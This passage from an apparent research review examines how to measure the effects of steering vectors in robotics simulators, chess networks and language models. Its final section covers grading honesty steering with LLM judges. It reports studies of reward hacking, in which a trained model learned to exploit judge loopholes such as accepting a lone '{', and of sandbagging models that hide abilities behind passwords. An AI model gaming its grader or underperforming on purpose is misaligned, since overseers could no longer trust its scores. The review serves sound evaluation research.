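Models can also complete some tasks without using the instruction. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.0% of runs in one LIBERO task group, compared with 100% with the instruction, evidently because it could infer the task from the scene. Success rates in that group might not reveal that a vector had destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. In another group, where several tasks share one scene, the empty instruction lowered success from 98.0% to 12.0%.

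When the unsteered model already succeeds in 99% of runs, as OpenVLA-OFT does on some groups, a steering vector can barely improve it. A model with high scores can also be fragile. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO results in which changing object positions cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found a block of 25 consecutive starting layouts on which π0.5 failed every time, though it succeeded 23 and 20 times out of 25 on the neighbouring blocks. Steered and unsteered runs therefore need to use the same layouts, or a difference in layouts could look like a huge effect of steering.

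Lei and colleagues chose tasks that avoided saturation, so their 66.2% does not estimate performance on the whole benchmark. They also used the simulator's verdicts both to build the vectors and to grade them, so new runs would not expose a faulty success condition. The same limitation applies to the vectors trained on a verifier's verdicts.

Simulated physics and images differ from real ones. A simulator approximates friction and contact, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on a real table. This probably affects gains from better grasping more than gains from choosing the right object. In Makowski and colleagues' experiment, changing the camera altered the model's behaviour even though the simulated building stayed the same.

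Their reasoning vector is the clearest example of a vector built in simulation and then used on a physical robot, but the trials without a control leave its benefit there uncertain. Lei and colleagues' physical tests compared steered and unsteered runs. With steering, π0.5 removed a memory module from a computer's motherboard in 22 of 50 attempts, up from 12, and pulled out a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6. The combined gain is about three standard errors. They report no random-vector control for these two tasks. They also build each vector from runs of the task it will steer, so the results do not show whether a vector from a simulator would have worked as well.

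## Measuring playing style, which an engine cannot score

When steering makes a robot arm move faster, this changes its style of movement, and only a separate count of finished tasks shows whether it still does its job. Chess also needs separate measures of how the model plays and how well it plays, and an engine supplies only the second.

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5, for example, White can support the centre quietly with d3, or offer a pawn with b4, the Evans Gambit, to gain time for an attack. If an engine rates the quiet move at +20 centipawns and the gambit at 0, choosing the gambit counts as a loss of 20 centipawns, or about two percentage points of winning probability on Lichess's formula. A careless quiet move that also led to 0 would get the same grade. If the engine rated both d3 and b4 at +20, a player who always chose the gambit and one who never did would both have a loss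 of zero.

An engine's score reflects a preference for riskier play only as error. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays aggressively, according to chess masters they recruited, and often sacrifices material for long-term gain. This style fits the network's much higher rating against people than against engines. Centipawn loss counts an unsound sacrifice as an error whether or not the opponent could have refuted it.

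### Counting behaviour on the board

An experimenter can instead measure style from what happens in the games: which side the king castles on, how many moves are pawn moves, how early the queens are exchanged, and how often a player gives up material. A program that replays the games can measure most of these using only the rules of chess. The experimenter then uses the engine separately to measure how much the change in behaviour weakened the play.

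Poker players keep similar counts. *Poker Arena* (2026) describes language models by the share of hands they choose to play and by the ratio of their bets and raises to their calls. The GPT model chose to play the largest share of hands, 32.0%, and finished in the middle of the field. Grok had the highest ratio, 3.34, and came second. Neither measure alone predicted the winnings.

Sacrifices are the hardest chess behaviour to count. A player who is a knight down may have given it up for an attack or overlooked a threat, and the material count is the same either way. Counting only sacrifices that leave the engine's evaluation unchanged would exclude oversights, but it would also exclude unsound sacrifices, which make up most of a reckless style.

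The counts also change for reasons unrelated to style. Some openings lead to early queen trades, and in others White usually castles queenside. A weak opponent who leaves pieces unprotected offers more captures and checks. The steered and unsteered networks should therefore play the same openings with the same colours against the same opponents. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter way to match positions. Its "Playstyle Distance" sorts game states into discrete types, keeps only the types that both players have met, and compares how often each player chose each action in them.

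Matching starting positions too closely can remove the effect being measured. If a vector makes a network more aggressive mainly through its choice of openings, games that all start from the same book positions will miss most of the change. Style is therefore worth measuring both in free games, which show what kind of game the network steers towards, and from matched positions, which show how it plays once it is there.

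### A network that follows written requests

Badanin's CHSM8, from October 2026, shows what such counts can reveal. Badanin first trained a 210-million-parameter transformer on 1.07 billion Lichess games. Language models then wrote about 30 million descriptions, each covering one side's playing style in a game, from that side's moves and a list of measured facts such as the castling side and the number of captures. CHSM8 learned to predict a player's moves from the matching description. In a short final stage, it learned to assign those moves a lower probability when given a description of a different game.

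CHSM8 takes the request as an input, and its weights were trained to use it. Nobody steered it with an added vector, so its results are not evidence about steering. However, Badanin's method of measuring them would also work for a steered network.

The final model played 2,000 games under each prompt against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000:

| Prompt | Queens traded by move 20 | Pawn moves, share of all moves | Queenside share of castling | Checks per move | Centipawn loss | Elo |
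|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 25.1% | 13% | 0.068 | 217 | 1797 |
| Trade queens early | 66% | 24.1% | 26% | 0.067 | 212 | 1784 |
| Push pawns | 18% | 31.9% | 5% | 0.044 | 242 | 1742 |
| Castle queenside, storm with pawns | 17% | 30.6% | 100% | 0.051 | 274 | 1717 |
| Attack at all costs | 8% | 24.9% | 16% | 0.075 | 280 | 1647 |

The castling prompt raised queenside castling from 13% to 94% of all games. The table shows 100% because it includes only the games in which CHSM8 castled. A model that castled queenside in ten games and did not castle in the other 1,990 would also get 100%.

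Trading queens early lowered the rating by 13 points, while castling queenside and advancing the pawns lowered it by 80. Each rating has an interval of about ±21 points, so the difference between two ratings is uncertain by about ±30, and the 13-point drop is within the noise. Before the final stage of training, the queen-trade prompt went with a slightly higher rating (1827 against 1792) and a lower centipawn loss (196 against 217). That need not mean better judgement, because positions without queens are probably easier to play. An experimenter who saw only the engine's grades would have seen a small improvement in play and missed that early queen trades had risen from 21% to 53% of games.

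To check that the prompts were specific, Badanin also measured each behaviour under the other three prompts. Queenside castling stayed at 13%. In another test, CHSM8 played a related model trained only on games. They played each book opening twice, swapping colours, and Badanin counted only the prompted side's moves after the book. The control prompt was a random description from the dataset, which served the same purpose as a random steering vector. With this prompt, every behaviour was at or below its level without a prompt.

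Training on descriptions also lowered the network's rating without a prompt, from 1837 to 1792 after the first stage and 1797 after the second. A steering vector causes no such lasting loss, since removing it restores the original network. Badanin could amplify a prompt's effect on the move probabilities without further training, much as a larger α strengthens a vector. At triple strength, the model from the first stage made 36.5% of its moves with pawns under the pawn prompt, up from 29.2%, but the rating loss from the attack prompt grew from 41 points to 417. Strengthening a steering vector may well weaken play in a similar way.

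The wording of a request did not reliably predict its effect. The first-stage model played as well as before when told to play badly on purpose, because every description in its training came from a game by a player rated at least 2200. But its rating dropped to 1637 when it was told to bring its queen out early and push random pawns. A steering vector's label should likewise not be trusted until someone has counted the vector's effects on play.

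### Faithful attack or bad play?

Badanin calls the change in rating under the attack prompt the "attack gap" and does not rely on it to distinguish faithful attacking from bad play. A model without search that follows an order to sacrifice at all costs will lose to an accurate engine, as will a model that plays badly.

The other counts are inconclusive. The rise in checks is small, about one extra check every 140 moves. The final stage of training widened the gap from 40 points to 150, but checks and captures per move hardly changed during that stage. Only early queen trades changed as one would expect of an attacker, falling from 14% of games to 8%.

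Badanin nevertheless used the gap as one of five measures for choosing among training runs, and counted a larger gap as better, assuming it reflected obedience. A run that merely played worse under the attack prompt would also have scored better on this measure. The fact card used for labelling already records sacrifices and pawn advances against the enemy king, and Badanin could count these in the model's own games. The results also depend on the opponent. The attack prompt barely increased checks against Stockfish but increased them more clearly against the model trained on human games.

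### Playing like a particular person

When the goal is to imitate one player's style, that player's own games can serve as the standard. For Mixture of Masters, Frisoni and colleagues made ten copies of Karvonen's 16-layer model and trained each on one grandmaster's moves. They then joined the five strongest copies into a single network, in which small routing layers choose two of the five at a time.

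They measured strength by the score against Stockfish, counting any illegal move as an immediate loss. At the weakest level, the original model scored 54.1% and the ten experts between 57.8% and 65.6%. The joined network scored about 15 points more than the original and also beat versions whose experts had learned from random shares of the same games. This score partly measures knowledge of the rules. Restricting the five experts to legal moves added 11 to 15 points, so a style that led to unusual positions, and hence to more illegal moves, would look weaker than it is.

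In held-out games, an expert's first choice matched its own grandmaster's move in 48.3% of positions on average, compared with 46.6% for the other experts on the same positions. The advantage ranged from 3.9 percentage points for Anish Giri to slightly below zero for Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whose 1,208 games were the smallest collection. Small differences are normal at this level, where most players would choose the same move. In CHSM8, naming the right player in the prompt instead of another raised the match rate from 53.7% to 55.5%.

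Experts also gave higher probabilities to their own grandmaster's moves. This advantage was largest in the opening but persisted into the endgame, so the experts had learned more than an opening repertoire. A third measure, the distance between two experts' activations, was larger on games by the players they imitate. Because this distance is measured inside the networks, it can't show whether their play looks different on the board.

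A separate classifier, trained on images of the board, came closer to judging whole games. It ranked the right grandmaster in its top five of ten 80% of the time for real games and 72% for games the experts played against Stockfish, where guessing would give 50%. Frisoni and colleagues judged the tool too unreliable for their main analysis. When training it, they left out games in which the opponent blundered, because the play that follows is mostly forced. In a steering experiment, that filter could remove games that show the effect of steering, since a sharper style may provoke blunders. Scoring only the moves up to the first blunder would keep those games.

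Human labels of playing style are also hard to rely on. In the team's survey of chess experts, 92% agreed that playing style exists, but the experts largely agreed on the dominant style of only four of the ten grandmasters.

Matching single moves can also be too strict, since a player might not repeat the same move in the same position. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, compare whole distributions. They kept Maia-2's weights fixed and trained one new input vector for each of 16 famous players, in place of the rating. To measure style, they compressed the board before and after each move into a point on a 15 × 15 grid, and compared the player's distribution P over the grid with the model's distribution Q:

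JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Model | Moves matched | Average divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, highest rating | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With player vectors | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With player vectors and a short search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
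| The player's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

Adding search improved the model's divergence but made it much worse by the other measure. The divergence compares totals, so a model could make the right kinds of move in the wrong positions and still do well. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search and the compression may simply smooth the distributions, and that some differences between players reflect the era they played in. Running the same search without the player vectors would be a useful control. If the divergence fell just as far, the improvement would have little to do with the individual players.

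### Style vectors

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) come closest to steering style with a vector in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*. Their chess model represents each of 47,864 Lichess players with a vector of 256 numbers, which sets the mixture of small weight changes that the network uses for that player. To increase a trait such as use of the bishop pair, they averaged the vectors of players more than two standard deviations above the mean on that trait and subtracted the average vector of all players. They then added the difference to the vectors of 2,000 random players.

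Omi and colleagues graded an edited network with Stockfish's handwritten formulas for style traits, measuring how much each move it chose changed a trait's value. They used a fixed set of positions, so every comparison was on the same positions. The intended trait rose, and the others changed modestly. But the edit alters the network's effective weights rather than its activations, and the same formulas were used both to select the players and to grade the outcome. Measuring any loss of playing strength would still require games.

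No published study appears to have steered a chess network's style through its activations and then measured the change over whole games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* steered Leela's concept preferences but graded the result by puzzles solved. An early version of CHSM8 worked more like activation steering. It compressed each request into one vector, so the layers that read the text added the same vector at every move. Under the relevant prompt, queenside castling rose from 10% to 39% of all castling. However, Badanin had trained the network to respond to these vectors, whereas a steering vector has to work on a network that was not trained with it. The later design, which let the network attend to each word separately, had already reached 98% halfway through training, though other parts of the setup had changed too.

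Researchers have measured the effects of activation steering by recording a model's choices in simpler games. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a language model divided $100 between itself and another player. Adding an altruism vector raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55, and an LLM judge also rated its text as more altruistic. The gift is the better evidence, because a model can sound generous and give nothing. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) measured appetite for risk by how large a lottery's reward had to be before the model chose the lottery over a safe option. Stronger steering towards risk lowered the required reward step by step, while increasingly intense prompts left it between 97 and 101 tokens.

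Measuring only the intended behaviour can make a vector look more specific than it is. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits of a language-model agent and measured all five traits under each vector. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration shifted their own measures by 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations, but both shifted autonomy (how seldom the agent turned to the user) by 1.29. All five vectors mainly made the agent act more and ask less. They still differed in which actions the agent took. With the tool-use vector, 88% of its actions were web searches, while with the autonomy vector, 48% were running code.

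A chess experiment would need the same grid, recording every count and the Elo rating under each style vector and under several random vectors. If the vectors for attacking, pawn storms and queenside castling all produced the same extra pawn moves and the same loss of Elo, the experimenter would have found only one style.

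## Grading steering where no reliable checker exists

No program can measure how honest an answer is the way it can count how often a chess network castles queenside, so researchers who steer language models towards honesty depend on judges that may be wrong. What they can borrow from steering research on chess, proofs and simulators depends on whether they want to reuse a vector, a method of building vectors or a way of testing them.

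### What could carry over from chess

A particular vector has the least chance of carrying over to a new setting. Karvonen's skill vector is a list of 512 numbers for each layer of one small network, and the same list would be meaningless in a network with different features. Even when moved between closely related language models, Sinii and colleagues' vectors ranged from almost as good as vectors made for the receiving model to harmful. Vectors built in simulation may also lose their effect on a physical robot.

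Subtracting one average activation from another has produced useful steering vectors in a chess model, a robot controller and many language models, though researchers usually searched over layers and strengths first. A method that works on average can still fail on particular inputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly they had to steer Gemma-2B before a concept appeared in each answer. They also measured the direction in which each prompt's activations moved when the prompt asked for the concept. Prompts whose activations moved in similar directions did not need similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.03).

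Testing methods carry over best to subjects without a reliable checker, because held-out cases, random vectors and equal numbers of attempts do not depend on the subject. These methods have changed several conclusions in chess and theorem proving. For example, SAE board edits with a reported success rate of 41% did no better than leaving the model unedited. An LLM judge can grade the same comparisons. A random-vector control can reveal mistakes the judge makes after any disturbance to the model, but not mistakes that only the real vector causes, such as high scores for answers that merely sound sincere.

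Success in chess cannot validate a vector for honesty. Suppose a researcher builds an honesty vector from answers written under instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. The honest answers may also be shorter or more hesitant, and the vector will contain those differences too. If it changed only such surface features, it might still satisfy the judge, whereas a chess vector with the same flaw would win no extra games. An honest answer matches what the model itself represents as true, and nobody has an answer key for that.

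### One judge's protocol

Robertson and colleagues wrote definitions of 20 concepts, including hedging, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-5 used each definition to write five pairs of opposing prompts, along with 100 questions for building the steering vector and 100 different questions for testing it. The steered model answered the test questions at every layer and strength they tried, in up to 256 tokens per answer, generating the most probable next token at each step.

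The judge, Gemma-3-12B, saw the question and the answer and gave two scores from 0 to 100. The concept score measures how strongly the answer displays the concept. The coherence score measures how well formed and on-topic the answer is, whether or not the concept is present. The grade for a setting is the average over all the test questions of

utility = (concept score + coherence score) / 2

The coherence score penalises vectors that add the concept but ruin the answer. But an ordinary unsteered answer that scores 0 for the concept and 100 for coherence has a utility of 50, and so does gibberish full of the concept that scores 100 and 0. When comparing judges, Robertson and colleagues instead multiplied the two scores and divided by 100, which gives both answers zero.

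The two scores are also hard to separate. As a baseline, Robertson and colleagues prompted for each concept without changing the activations. Average coherence was above 70 for 17 of the 20 concepts, but only 48 for self-deprecation and 46 for apathy. The judge apparently scores indifferent or self-doubting answers as partly incoherent, so even a vector that produced these traits perfectly would lose coherence points.

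The judge's instructions describe a coherence score of 100 as meaning no hallucinations, but they also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Answers written under a prompt to hallucinate averaged 93 for hallucination and 86 for coherence. The judge has no reference answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether a confident detail is false.

GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite rescored 88,000 answers that Gemma-3-12B had already scored. The average concept score was 59.2 from Gemma, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Nova, so comparing scores from papers that used different judges could be badly misleading. Within this study, the judges ranked the settings similarly, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.94. But all three chose the same best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts, and for 4 concepts each chose a different one. Even when their choices differed, the chosen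 settings had similar utilities. Agreement among judges is still weaker evidence than a checked proof, because language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Agreement with people

Researchers also compare judges with human raters. Gao and colleagues report 94% agreement on 102 answers, and *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports agreement on 248 of 250. Both tests used only three coarse labels.

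Gao and colleagues' judge labelled each answer as normal, related to the target concept or corrupted, and one annotator checked a sample of 102 labels. Half of these labels were "corrupted", and corrupted text is easy to recognise. The reported precision figures imply that the annotator agreed with 50 of those 51 labels and with 46 of the other 51 (90%).

Li and Kasneci had GPT-4o label answers as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. In both cases where it disagreed with the human, GPT-4o chose partial refusal and the human chose full refusal. One of these answers declined to help obtain a birth certificate for the fictional character Totoro but offered help with a real person's. GPT-4o also rated answers from 0 to 10 for power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and confidence in the steered model's own language skills. Those ratings measure whether the steering worked, but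 the 250 checks did not cover them.

Agreement can also be high simply because one label is much more common than the others. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares a judge with a separate classifier on 45,200 responses to harmful requests. The two agreed in 94.9% of cases. However, the judge marked only 10.0% of the responses as compliant and the classifier marked 11.5% as harmful, so they would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

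κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.74. A judge that never marked a response as compliant would have agreed with the classifier 88.5% of the time, but its κ would have been zero.

Judges seem to do worse on subtler questions. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports a κ of 0.83 between judge and human labels, which classed steering as too weak, successful or excessive. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge and a human agreed in 92% of cases on whether an answer showed a described effect. For reasoning strategies, *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement on average and 75% for procedural planning. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), where the task was to choose which of two answers emphasises a value more, κ was 0.51 between the judge and people and 0.39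 between judges. The samples and measures differ, so the trend is only suggestive.

People also disagree with one another. Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier validation of their style of judge, in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings (0.58) about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other (0.57), but a correlation of 0.58 leaves two thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports moderately strong agreement (about 0.70) between a judge and one annotator on 50 answers. It also warns that a single model often both writes and grades the text in steering research.

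None of these checks can reveal a mistake that people and judges share, such as giving a high score to a dishonest answer that sounds honest.

### Which loopholes training finds

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may fail once a model learns to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it only through an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers tried to predict which of 14 such patterns the model would exploit first.

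A pattern can earn a reward only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Its exposure is therefore

exposure = (share of answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts)

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and gets past the judge 20% of the time earns about 2.0 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and gets past the judge 85% of the time earns about 0.7. The more common pattern should spread first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

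The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited a loophole in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false acceptance rate in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, where the judges rejected most answers. An accepted trick therefore stood out more and had about 2.6 times as much influence on training as it did on easy problems.

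Judges that were highly accurate on ordinary answers could still be exploited. In all three runs on hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy, but it exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%. In two repeated runs with an exploited loophole blocked, the model exploited another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original one.

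Lyu and colleagues changed the model's weights, but a search for steering vectors can exploit a judge in the same way. Sinii and colleagues' vector made the model begin its answers with "To", and another vector could make it write a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring vector may then be selecting for the judge's mistakes. To check for this, the researcher has to measure how often the steered model produces each such pattern, as well as how often the judge accepts its answers.

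### Steering the judge

Language models used as judges can themselves be steered. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a mathematical solution and either name its first wrong step or accept the whole solution. Zhou and colleagues call these models verifiers, although they are often wrong.

They had the model check each flawed solution 16 times and kept those where some checks found the error and others found nothing wrong. The strictness vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups of checks, taken just before the model begins to discuss the wrong step. At the best setting for Qwen3-8B, adding this vector reduced missed errors by 33.3%. A leniency vector, built similarly from correct solutions, reduced false rejections by 56.5%. When they applied either vector to every solution, it reduced one kind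 of mistake but increased the other.

A judge's verdict therefore depends on its strictness and the wording of its prompt as well as on the solution. When Zhou and colleagues told a smaller Qwen model to be more critical, the share of flawed school-level solutions in which it found the error rose from 18% to 22%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 96% to 77%. If the steered model also acts as the judge, the vector could raise the score by making the judge more lenient without improving any answers.

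### Calibrating on known answers

Tasks with known answers can reveal how often a judge makes each kind of mistake. Suppose it accepts a share a of good answers and a share b of bad ones. The true share of good answers is then

p = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it accepts 55% of all answers, half of them are good. If its acceptance rate rises to 62% after steering, the same error rates imply that 60% are now good. But steering may have changed those error rates. If the vector made bad answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepted 34% of them, it would accept 62% of all answers even though still only half were good. The researcher therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for steered and unsteered answers.

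Calibrating a judge on easy tasks can also overstate its reliability on harder ones. Zhou and colleagues used about 11,000 solutions with automatically generated labels to build their vectors and to train a probe that decides which vector each new solution needs. They measured F1, which here combines accuracy on correct and flawed solutions. On ProcessBench, where problems range from school exercises to olympiads, the method raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3. On Hard2Verify, which draws on recent competitions, it raised the same model's F1 in reasoning mode from 29.1 to 33.4. The steered model accepted 76% of the correct solutions there but found the error in only 21.5% of the flawed ones.

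### Consistency checks

A grader can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for answers that cannot all be correct. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero with enough search to play at a superhuman level. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the evaluation, and neither should playing the only legal move.

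| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | Evaluations differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

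Large violations were rare in chess but common in language models. GPT-4, for instance, sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after Fluri and colleagues added crimes to the suspect's record. A steering experiment could count such violations with the steering vector, without it and with random vectors.

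A violation shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. A lack of violations is weak evidence of accuracy, because a vector that made the model answer 50% to every question would satisfy the World Cup rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but a model that repeated the same lie would still pass.

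### Planted traits and hidden abilities

Researchers can also create a known answer by training a trait into a model. Lyu and colleagues had to do this because their 14 patterns appeared in only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them, and varied these shares between runs. When they measured how often the fine-tuned models produced each pattern, the order of frequency matched the training data. A steering study could train in a habit such as flattery, then test whether a vector restores the original model's behaviour.

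A method that works on a planted habit may not work on a natural one. Lyu and colleagues caution that planting patterns does not reproduce how they arise on their own. The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. A habit trained in that heavily may be easier to find and remove than one that developed during ordinary training.

Researchers can run a cleaner test by deliberately limiting a model's performance, because they then know how well it can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice and colleagues added random noise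 to the weights of deliberately underperforming models. Some of these models improved, whereas noise normally lowers a model's score. Both methods change the weights, so they do not show that activation steering would work.

Activation steering has improved scores on automatically graded tasks where nobody had deliberately hidden an ability. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector raised a Qwen model's scores, mostly by drawing on mathematical ability the model already had. Zhou and colleagues may have found another example. Their probe estimated from the judge's activations whether a solution was correct, and using that estimate to choose the steering vector improved the judge's verdicts. The activations may have contained information that the verdicts did not reflect, but the probe was trained on labelled solutions and could have supplied some of the skill itself.

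### Checkable tasks and later outcomes

Many open-ended jobs contain parts that a program can grade. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt presents them as product work, but only 30% of closely matched tasks presented as safety research. A researcher could steer the model to work equally hard under both framings, then grade the same pairs of tasks with and without the steering vector. A successful vector would close the gap by raising the lower score without reducing the higher one.

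Tasks with checkable answers can also reveal side effects of steering. When Li and Kasneci steered Llama-3.1-8B towards accepting correction, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81.9% to 75.1%. The same kind of vector left Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged. These scores don't measure whether either model became more willing to accept correction, so grading that trait still required a judge.

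Forecasts eventually receive a grade from events. The Brier score of a forecast is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to events that happen 70% of the time. Its average score is 0.25. If a vector lowered the stated probability to 70%, the average would be 0.21. With the same questions in both arms, the experimenter would need about 165 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. The answers might take months to arrive, and by then the model may be out of date.

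Some outcomes never become known. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can check once the suspect is jailed. A steering vector that makes a model recommend jail more often also reduces the number of predictions anyone can grade.

### Are verifiable domains good test beds?

The argument for developing steering methods in chess, proofs and simulated worlds is that mistakes are easier to detect there. In chess, researchers know which pieces are on the board, so they can tell whether an edit removed the right one. They can also test thousands of cases and many control vectors without relying on a judge whose own errors might explain the result.

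The opposing argument is that these domains have unusually clear goals. A chess player wants to win, and a piece is either on a square or not. Honesty, by contrast, depends on context, since leaving out a detail can be tactful in one conversation and misleading in another. Even the researchers who steered Maia-2 do not claim that language models underperform by the same mechanism. Consistency checks also found far fewer serious failures in Leela than in language models, which is another reason for caution.

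A clearly defined concept is not necessarily easier to steer, however. In Robertson and colleagues' tests, the direction for "numerical" (including many numbers and dates) varied more between questions than the direction for hallucination, although a program can count numbers and recognising a hallucination requires knowing the facts. The clearer objection is therefore that tests in verifiable domains can show that a method found a useful direction, but not that a judge would recognise a useful direction for honesty.

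Failures in these domains are also informative, but they don't rule a method out. Steering with SAE features had almost no effect when Davis and colleagues tried to remove chess pieces, but it helped Maia-2 respond to threats. A method that succeeds in these domains is worth trying on honesty, but it still has to be tested there.

Researchers could test an LLM judge on a concept that is easy to check, such as "numerical". They could steer a language model with many vectors for that concept, have the judge rank the vectors, and compare the ranking with a simple count of the numbers in the answers. If the judge often preferred the wrong vector even on this concept, its ranking of honesty vectors would deserve little trust.
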